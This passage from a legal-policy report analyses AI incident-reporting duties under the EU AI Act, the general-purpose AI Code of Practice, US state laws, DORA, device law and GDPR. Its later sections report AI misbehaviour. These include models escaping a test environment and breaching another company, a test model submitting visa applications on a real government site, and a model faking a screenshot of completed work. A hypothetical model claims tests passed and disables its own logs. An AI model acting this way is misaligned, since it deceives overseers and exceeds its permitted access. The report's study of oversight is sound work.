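**Fundamental rights.** The remaining harm is the infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". This category matters most for false outputs, because systems that score, rank and identify people are more likely to treat them unfairly than to injure them. The Act does not require the infringement to be serious, but the Commission would read it as requiring reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that frequently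 misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

One of the Commission's own examples of indirect causation is a false credit score that leads to a refused loan. Under this reading, the provider of the high-risk system would probably not have to report the false score if only one person was refused. The score clearly caused the refusal, but a refused loan does not fit the draft's descriptions of harm to health, infrastructure or property, and one refusal is not an infringement on a large scale.

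### What starts the clock

Article 73 sets three outer limits:

| Serious incident | Latest time for the provider's report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after awareness |

These periods are outer limits. In an ordinary case, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. If the investigation is still inconclusive at the deadline, the provider can submit an incomplete report and follow it with a complete one.

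The European Commission's draft does not define awareness. Knowing about a false output cannot be enough, because an error that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident. If a provider finds a scoring error in March and learns in June that it led to a patient's injury, the 15 days should run from June. The case is harder when a provider knows about the injury but not that its own system was involved. Treating that provider as aware of a serious incident would be strange, since causation is part of the definition.

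A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. The Commission would apply the two-day limit only if the breach is also a serious incident. A hiring tool that rejected women in three countries at once could meet both conditions. Many rights infringements are not reportable because they are not large-scale, but those that are reportable may have the shortest deadline.

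The business that uses the system is often the first to learn about the harm, and the Commission's draft would give it 24 hours to inform the provider under Article 26(5). If the business cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's obligations. Under the draft, 24 hours without an answer would count as being unable to reach the provider. An employer whose software vendor ignored an email over a weekend could therefore become responsible for investigating the vendor's system.

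This handover may explain a puzzling phrase in the EU AI Act, which counts the maximum reporting deadlines from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. The phrase could mean that a deployer's knowledge always starts the provider's deadline, or it could refer only to deployers that have taken over the duty to report. Under the first reading, half of a two-day deadline could pass before the provider learns of the incident.

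### Keeping the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission would extend this restriction to any change that could hinder the assessment, such as updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools or modifying log files.

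The restriction is a problem for a provider that has found a dangerous fault. If a dispatch system is labelling heart attacks as routine, every hour's delay in correcting it could lead to deaths. The provider can notify the authority first, with an incomplete report if necessary, and then correct the system. It should also keep a copy of the faulty version.

Keeping a copy can be difficult when the system runs on another company's language model. To reproduce a false answer, investigators may need the same model version, instructions and source documents. The model's developer may have replaced that version. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A sensible agreement would cover how long the supplier keeps old versions.

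The Commission's template has separate parts for administrative details, the AI system, the incident and the provider's analysis, with room for further comments. A provider can therefore describe a wrong output and its consequences before it can explain why the system produced it.

### When another law takes over

The wrong scan reading is the Commission's clearest example of a false output that indirectly harms somebody, but it would rarely lead to a full report under Article 73, because diagnostic software is normally a medical device. For medical devices and their safety components, the EU AI Act requires reports only of rights infringements, and EU medical device law covers reports of injuries. A tool that missed one tumour would fall under the medical device rules. If it systematically missed tumours in patients of one ethnic group, the provider might also have to report under the AI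 Act.

A similar limit applies to Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The European Commission expects these laws to replace much of Article 73 for critical infrastructure and finance, again leaving only rights infringements to report under the article. Article 73 does not cover cars or aircraft, and the Omnibus removed machinery from its scope too. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

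Hiring is a better example of a use fully covered by Article 73, because employers and recruitment software companies generally have no equivalent reporting duty under other laws. But hiring errors mostly harm people's rights, not their health or property, so whether many false outputs are reportable depends on whether the infringement is large enough to meet the draft's threshold.

### Whether the Omnibus postponed Article 73

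Article 73 still begins to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III of the AI Act, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI (2026)*, a guide to the changes, describes 2 August 2026 as the start of the remaining provisions that the Omnibus had not postponed. The postponed sections, which include the deployer's duty to notify the provider, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted their start to depend on technical standards being ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) recounts.

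In practice, though, it is hard to identify anyone who must report yet. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The transitional rules also suggest that no one must report yet. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed sections start to apply, the AI Act binds its provider only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. This covers every system on sale in December 2026. The most natural reading is that Article 73 formally applies but binds no providers until December 2027, although the legislators left some doubt by not expressly postponing it.

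The transitional rule will also leave gaps after 2027. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the reporting rule indefinitely, even if the vendor keeps selling it, as long as its design never changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Vendors update AI software often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Replacing the underlying language model probably should count, since it can change which false outputs the system produces.

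### Reports that go to the AI Office

The Omnibus changed who receives some reports. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). If one of these systems is high-risk, its provider must report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority, under the same deadlines as before.

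If a laboratory sold a hiring tool built on its own model, it would report to the AI Office. A separate software company that built a similar tool on the same model would report to the national authority, even if the model had made the same error in both tools. The authorities would need to share information to compare such cases.

National authorities remain responsible for some systems built on a company's own model. These exceptions cover regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

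The AI Office must promptly pass the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. That may not be where the harm occurred. If an Irish company's hiring tool wrongly rejected applicants in Poland, the AI Office would inform the Irish authority. The Polish authority might learn of the incident from the employer, because national authorities still supervise independent deployers.

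AI Office supervision does not make a system high-risk, so the office may supervise a large search engine's AI summaries even if a false one is not reportable under Article 73. Article 55 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft does not cover.

### Objections to the draft

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the undefined and vague terms in the Act's definition, which make it hard for companies to design reporting procedures. The draft clarifies some terms, particularly harm to health, but leaves others open. It sets no number for "large scale", and one of its examples of a serious infrastructure disruption is simply a disruption of social and economic activities. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*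 asked for examples of infringements that would and would not count as serious incidents. It also asked whether the duties in five other EU laws were "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent to Article 73, which providers need to know before they can tell which harms to report.

Another objection is that Article 73 leaves out near misses. The European Commission describes the reporting duty as an early warning system, but a provider has nothing to report until somebody has suffered harm. If an AI system labels a dying patient low-risk and a nurse notices in time to intervene, the authority loses a useful warning. By contrast, EU law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services, even if they have not yet done so.

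The rest of the AI Act weakens this objection. A deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. A provider that becomes aware of such a risk must investigate and inform the authorities. These duties could cover the nurse's discovery if it revealed a continuing fault, but they are less likely to cover an isolated error with no apparent wider cause.

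The objection to the large-scale requirement is stronger. The Act attaches the word "serious" to harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not to infringements of rights. A court could conclude that the legislators left it out deliberately. The Commission answers that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents, so "infringements of rights" must be read narrowly. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident gives this some support because it requires a "serious" violation of human rights. The Commission aims to align its approach with the OECD's where possible. But a violation can be serious without being widespread. If a false facial recognition match put one innocent man in prison for a month, the OECD's wording would probably cover it, while the Commission's draft might not.

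The Commission defends its narrow reading as a way to filter out reports that require no action. Too many reports would burden authorities, which must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving each one and notify the Commission of every serious incident. If a hiring tool screened a million applicants a year and unlawfully rejected one in a thousand, reporting each case separately would produce 1,000 notifications about what might be a single fault. The provider could instead file one report for all the cases with the same cause, as EU financial firms already do for technology failures. This would limit the number of reports without requiring large-scale harm, so a single grave infringement could still qualify as a serious incident.

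The large-scale requirement also works only if somebody can see how many people were affected. If 200 employers each wrongly reject one applicant, none of them has identified a serious incident in the Commission's sense, so none has to send the 24-hour notice. The provider must monitor its system after sale and may learn of these cases that way. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on what a monitoring plan should contain. A provider whose plan does not include asking employers about individual rejections may never discover that the 200 cases have the same cause.

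## Reporting rules for developers of the most capable models

If a shop chatbot's cleaning advice put a customer in hospital, Article 73 of the AI Act would not require anyone to report it, but the company that trained the underlying model might still have to. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report incidents, regardless of what people use the model for. California, New York and Illinois have also passed reporting laws for such developers, but one customer's stay in hospital would fall far below their thresholds.

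### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate other models, as its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. "Serious incident" has the same definition as in Article 73, so a false output is reportable only if it leads to one of the four harms in that definition.

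Article 55 already binds developers, although Article 73 probably won't bind anyone until December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Article 55 duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released after that date. Developers of older models must comply by 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

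"Without undue delay" gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments, supplies one for the companies that sign it. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The deadlines depend on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

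| Result | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. This is clearer than the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which does not define awareness.

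After the initial report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. It can cover several similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the first incident. It must keep its records for at least five years.

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. The final report adds a root cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them, and related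 patterns the developer has found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. A near miss therefore doesn't require a report by itself, but the AI Office may learn of it from the final report on an incident that did cause harm.

A developer that does not yet have some of this information must record the gap and file anyway. Filing is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal is not sure this principle will hold in practice.

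### Which chatbot answers could qualify

Bad medical advice is the clearest candidate for a reportable incident. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether he needs a doctor, and it tells him he has indigestion and can wait until Monday. On Sunday he has a heart attack that permanently damages his heart. If the wrong answer led to the damage, a developer that had signed the Code would have 15 days to report it, or 10 if the man had died.

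The developer would need several kinds of evidence to establish that link. The conversation would show what symptoms the man described and what the model told him. His messages to his family might show that he stayed at home because of the answer. A cardiologist would have to judge whether treatment on Friday would probably have prevented the damage. If the man had already decided not to see a doctor, or if the damage was unavoidable by the time he asked, the wrong answer did not lead to the harm.

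This is the causal test from the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems. The draft does not cover Article 55, but both reporting duties use the same definition of a serious incident, so it would be odd to apply a different test. Under the Code, a reasonably likely causal link is enough for an initial report, even if the developer does not yet have all the evidence.

Finding the case may be harder than analysing it. The developer probably has the conversation if the man used its own app, but may never hear about him if he used a pharmacy's chatbot built on the same model. The Code therefore requires signatories to tell users and downstream companies how to report incidents to them, and to review outside sources, including police and media reports, social media and incident databases. A developer could learn of an incident it must report from a news-based record that nobody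 had a duty to create.

A wrong refund deadline that costs a customer £80 would not qualify, because that is hard to call serious harm to property. A chatbot's false claim that a named man is a convicted thief is a harder case, because it may infringe his rights under EU data protection law. The Commission's draft for high-risk systems would require reports only of large-scale infringements, but the Code's list has no such limit. If the draft's limit does not carry over to Article 55, a single false accusation could be reportable.

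On a plain reading of Article 55, the developer of a covered model must report the heart attack even if the error was unremarkable. The article's paragraph on risk assessment refers expressly to systemic risks, while its paragraph on reporting refers only to serious incidents. A developer might still object that one man's heart attack, or damage to one man's reputation, has nothing to do with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with effects that can spread at scale, and a much weaker model could have given the same bad advice about chest pain.

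### The first test of the EU rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the event publicly and reported it to the AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers still disagree about whether OpenAI was required to report the event.

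The argument against a duty to report relies on the Act's definition. The event did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure. It is also doubtful that the event infringed fundamental rights or seriously harmed property. Fischer and Presta therefore think it arguably falls outside the definition.

The argument for a duty relies largely on the Code, which lists a serious cybersecurity breach separately from the other harms and gives it a five-day deadline. That deadline would make little sense if a breach became reportable only after causing one of those harms. Fischer and Presta add that Commission guidance also treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. But neither a voluntary code nor non-binding guidance can widen a definition in the Act, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on this. Companies that have signed the Code have still promised to report such breaches,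 whatever the Court might decide about companies that have not.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article in support of the narrower reading, which understates how much the two sides disagree. Both pairs of authors agree, however, that the Act may not cover the next event of this kind.

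Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the further question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and at least one of the OpenAI models was unreleased. The Code's reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, but its legal force again depends on the Act. Whether the Act covers models in testing matters less for false statements, because those made in a closed test seldom mislead anyone outside the company.

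OpenAI's decision to report does not settle the dispute, since a company may report out of caution. The Commission has not settled it either. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many recent incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator can ask these questions without first deciding whether any event met the definition.

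If the Commission's view prevails, developers will have to report a serious cybersecurity breach even without proof of injury or serious property damage. Misinformation has no equivalent entry, so little would change for false outputs. The developer would still have nothing to report unless the man with chest pain suffered serious harm, however dangerous the advice was.

### Three American state laws

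California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU figure, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under Article 55 but not under SB 53. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services:

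- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

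"Catastrophic" means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York had originally planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but its legislators replaced it with California's definition.

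| Law | Status in December 2026 | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |

These laws are much narrower than Article 55. In the heart attack case, nobody stole the model's weights. Bad advice alone doesn't mean the developer has lost control of the chatbot, since the developer can still correct it or switch it off. One injury is also far below the catastrophic scale. The developer could therefore have to report the wrong answer within 15 days under Article 55, even if California law doesn't require a report.

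Financial harm is even less likely to qualify. If a chatbot's false refund deadline cost each customer $100, it would have to mislead more than ten million customers to cause over $1 billion in losses. Legislators designed these laws for disasters, and other laws cover refunds and medical injuries. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a government will usually know about a disaster of that size before any report arrives. They also note that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary.

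### When a model deceives its own developer

The fourth kind of critical safety incident is the only one that directly concerns deception and the only one that doesn't require actual harm. An ordinary hallucination doesn't meet the first condition for this kind of incident, because it misleads a customer, not the developer.

A false statement to the developer is not enough on its own to make an incident reportable. Suppose engineers ask a model to test some software, and it tells them that every test passed when it ran none. The engineers have been misled, perhaps with serious consequences, but the model has not weakened anyone's control over it. If the model instead switched off the logs of its own actions and told the engineers that the logs were complete, it would undermine monitoring. The developer would then have to decide whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe,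 and whether it happened outside an evaluation designed to produce such behaviour.

Arnold and Llerena describe a real case from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR asked a model to update a web app, and the model instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. The screenshot was plainly misleading, and more troubling than a wrong refund date because it suggested that the model had done the work. The case would probably still fall outside the clause, since METR was not the model's developer and the screenshot did not disable any controls.

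GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* applies the clause to the Hugging Face incident and finds it uncertain whether the incident meets each condition. The models got around restrictions that OpenAI had placed on them, but public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide this. OpenAI was testing the models' cybersecurity abilities and had not designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the incident caused no physical injury and only limited financial harm. According to the paper, California officials decided that the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

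The word "deceptive" is part of the difficulty. If it requires an intention to mislead, investigators have to determine whether the model had one. The EU's Code avoids some of this problem by defining deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour aimed at evading oversight. A chatbot that repeatedly gave customers the same false answer might meet that definition without any intention to mislead. But the Code uses the definition to assess risks and does not make deception a ground for reporting, so the repeated answer would be reportable only if it caused one of the listed harms.

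Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk of catastrophe rose, until someone has investigated, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would keep deception as a sufficient reason to report but not a necessary one, and would add events that are unexpected or that reveal failures of safety and security. GovAI would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, which the EU does not require.

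These proposals would probably have covered the Hugging Face incident. They would cover few false statements to customers, because most of those reveal nothing unexpected about a model. If legislators extended the duty to near misses, they would have to state how serious the potential harm must be. Otherwise, a developer with hundreds of millions of users might have to report every piece of bad medical advice that a user ignored.

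### Reporting duties elsewhere

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report models that escape their test environments, but the White House has begun to demand such reports. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and later put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. Until the government defines an incident for the reporting process, developers cannot know whether they would have to report a false answer that harms a member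 of the public.

Outside the United States, few governments require the companies that build the models to report incidents. Wei and Heim found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. They searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and proposals for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and serious incident reporting.

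Eleven of the twenty had at least one provision on every subject, but only five of those had more than one on each. The other nine had no provision on at least one subject, though not necessarily reporting. Only 22% of all provisions in the sample were in binding law, so a country can appear to have incident reporting because a strategy document recommends it, even though no company has to report anything.

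Schwab and colleagues also found some of the gaps that earlier work had identified in SB 53 and the AI Act, such as the lack of any duty to report near misses and of any way to combine related incidents too small to report individually.

Where binding reporting duties exist, they mostly come from older rules for businesses such as supervised financial firms and online platforms. If a bank's chatbot misled customers in one of these countries, the bank might have to tell its financial regulator, but the company that trained the model would usually have no duty to report.

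## Thresholds and materiality in finance, medicine, data protection, consumer and securities law

An EU bank whose chatbot misleads customers may have to report it under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, DORA has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major failures of their information and communication technology (ICT) to their supervisor. Medical device makers, organizations that hold personal data and companies listed on American stock exchanges have their own reporting duties. Legislators wrote most of these rules before chatbots were common, so it is not obvious how they apply to a false answer.

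The duty to report also tends to fall on a different party. Article 73 of the AI Act puts it on the provider, whereas under DORA the bank reports even if another company built its chatbot.

### Finance: whether a wrong answer is an incident at all

BaFin, the German financial supervisor, explains DORA's definition in *How does DORA define “ICT-related incident”?* (2025). An ICT-related incident is an unplanned event, or a series of linked events, that compromises the security of network and information systems. It must also harm either the firm's services or the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.

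Suppose a bank's chatbot tells customers they can repay a loan early for free, when the bank charges €45. The wrong answer is unplanned and arguably makes the bank's service worse. It is much harder to say that it compromises the security of anything, because the model is producing plausible text as it normally does, and the correct fee in the bank's records hasn't changed.

BaFin's *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen* (2025), a non-binding guide to AI risks, mostly supports this reading. Its case study of an AI assistant for bank staff lists hallucinations among the challenges that are "not directly" relevant to ICT. It also notes that DORA protects data integrity but has no rules on other aspects of data quality, such as accuracy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets DORA's thresholds, defines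 a loss of integrity narrowly, as an unauthorised modification that makes data inaccurate or incomplete, and a chatbot that misquotes a fee has not modified any data.

But the same guide notes that the reporting duty can cover incidents in AI systems, and it recommends that firms detect incidents caused by model errors. PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector* interprets this to mean that a firm's incident procedures should explicitly cover model errors and unexpected behaviour. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) predicts that supervisors will use the guide as a benchmark, although it is not binding.

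The passages are compatible if a model error is a reason to investigate and not automatically an incident. The cause would then decide most cases, even when the customer reads the same false answer. If an attacker edits the fee document that the chatbot uses, someone has modified data without permission, and the false answers result from a security breach. If a faulty update disconnects the chatbot from the document, so that it generates fees without a source, the bank has a technical failure similar to an ordinary outage, which DORA probably covers. If the chatbot has access to the correct document and still gets the fee wrong, DORA probably doesn't cover the error.

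Payments are an exception. DORA also covers "operational or security payment-related incidents" at banks and payment firms, and harm to payment data or services is enough to meet that definition, even if security is not compromised. A chatbot that gave customers the wrong account number for a transfer might therefore cause a reportable incident, while the same chatbot's mistake about a loan fee would not.

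### How DORA's thresholds combine

An incident is major, and so reportable, only if it affected critical services. These include systems that support the firm's critical or important functions, and financial services that require authorisation or that authorities supervise. The incident must then meet at least two of six thresholds:

| Criterion | Main ways to meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of average daily transactions |
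| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a material loss of clients |
| Duration | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for systems that support critical functions |
| Geography | An impact in two or more member states |
| Data | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
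| Cost | More than €100,000 |

There is one shortcut. If an intruder gains malicious access that may lead to data losses, the incident is major without a second threshold.

Suppose that a faulty update caused the wrong answers about the loan fee. The bank operates in Germany and Austria, and 600,000 customers use the chatbot. Over three days it gives 70,000 of them the wrong answer, and 2,000 repay a loan because of it. The bank refunds them all and spends €15,000 on lawyers and overtime:

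2,000 × €45 + €15,000 = €105,000

That is over the cost threshold, because the European Commission counts compensation, legal advice and extra staff costs, and does not let firms subtract what they later recover. The incident also lasted more than 24 hours, and if some of the 2,000 live in Austria, it affected two member states. The client threshold is less clear. The 70,000 who saw the wrong answer are 11.7% of users, but the regulation counts only clients who could not use the service or were adversely affected by the incident. The bank would presumably count only the 2,000, or 0.3%.

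The incident therefore meets three thresholds, and only two are required. The bank's best remaining argument is that a chatbot that describes loans is not part of the critical service of lending.

False answers easily meet some of these thresholds. People notice a crashed payment system within minutes, but a chatbot that misquotes a fee seems to be working, so the error will often last more than a day. Organizations usually discover it through repeated complaints, which meet the reputation threshold. Meeting the duration and reputation thresholds is enough, however few customers are affected. Gomez and colleagues present DORA's measurable thresholds as a middle course between the AI Act's undefined "serious harm" and the 50 casualties in California's SB 53. That is fair for outages, but the thresholds would exclude few false outputs. The decision to report those would depend mainly on whether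 there was an ICT-related incident and whether it affected a critical service, which are harder to measure.

Under DORA, related incidents count together as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and together they meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such patterns every month, though the smallest are exempt. Hallucinations that fall outside DORA's definition of an incident can't be combined this way, however many there are.

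The deadlines are far shorter than the AI Act's. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), a firm must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the firm takes more than 24 hours to classify the incident as major, it still has four hours after doing so. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report covering the root cause and costs is due within a month of the fuller report. If a deadline falls on a weekend, some smaller firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can't.

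Reporting near misses is voluntary. A firm may notify its supervisor of a "significant cyber threat", which must be highly likely to materialise and capable of affecting critical functions or other firms and their clients. A flaw that let outsiders control the chatbot's answers with hidden instructions might qualify. A wrong fee that an employee corrected before anyone relied on it would not, although the bank may well want to record it. Gomez and colleagues note that the Basel II rules on banks' operational risk treat data on near misses as an input to risk management.

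### Medicine: events that might have caused harm

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. This covers near misses, which the AI Act's definition leaves out because it uses only "leads to".

Suppose that software for reading chest scans marks a tumour as harmless, and a radiologist notices in time. The manufacturer may still have to report the error under device law, because it might have led to a serious deterioration in the patient's health. For injuries, device law largely applies in place of Article 73 of the AI Act, so device law's broader wording will govern most diagnostic AI. When a provider must report the same event under both laws, it can refer to the device-law report in a field of the draft AI Act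 template, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

The manufacturer normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone died or suffered an unanticipated serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious public health threat. If the manufacturer is unsure whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it.

However, a missed tumour is not automatically an incident. The Medical Device Regulation's definition covers malfunctions, worsening performance, inadequate instructions, undesirable side effects and user errors caused by a device's ergonomic features. If a manufacturer states that its software finds 94% of tumours, the software will miss six in every hundred while performing as described, so the manufacturer could argue that one miss is not a malfunction.

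The EU's separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood and tissue, exempts "expected erroneous results" from individual reports if the manufacturer has documented and quantified them. The manufacturer must instead report a significant increase in such results compared with the stated performance. If software that reads tissue slides has a documented miss rate of 6%, a single expected miss needs no report, but a rise to 9% might. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI errors that never stop. Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, by contrast, a misclassification can probably count as an incident even if it falls within the stated error rate.

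The exemption depends on a stated error rate. A manufacturer can measure a tissue test's error rate because the test has a defined task. A shop's chatbot answers whatever customers ask, so its supplier would find it hard to state a single meaningful rate, and even harder to show that the rate had changed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires reports before anyone is hurt. A manufacturer must report if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The usual limit is 30 calendar days, or five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. In the chest scan example, the manufacturer would have to decide whether the software malfunctioned and whether the next radiologist would be likely to miss the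 tumour too.

Hospitals have narrower duties. They must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, but reporting malfunctions is voluntary. If the radiologist corrects the error and nobody reports it, the manufacturer may never find out.

### What device reports show about AI errors

In *More than Algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports to the FDA, dating from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Only 16% (about 43 reports) described actual harm. Another 66% described hazards that could have caused harm, and 4% described near misses in which somebody intervened. A rule that required actual harm would have excluded most of these reports.

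In the study, problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Problems with how people used a device made up only 7%, but they were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device itself. False outputs from these devices often resulted from bad scans, so it is risky to assume that the model was at fault. The reports predate the spread of chatbots, so they offer little evidence about invented facts in AI-written medical notes.

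AI errors are also hard to find in the FDA's database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system is insufficient for judging whether they are safe and effective. The standard categories suit a broken part better than a model that performs worse on patients who differ from those in its training data. A doctor who sees one wrong result may have no reason to suspect such a pattern.

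Neither system covers a case where a general chatbot tells a man with chest pain to wait until Monday to see a doctor. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and developers of general chatbots usually say theirs have no such purpose.

### Data protection: inaccurate data and data breaches

In 2024 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. He had done none of this, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. In March 2025 the privacy organization noyb filed a complaint on his behalf against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority.

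noyb's complaint against OpenAI relies on Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires personal data to be accurate and organizations to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. A statement about an identifiable person can be personal data even if it is false. noyb asked the data protection authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model.

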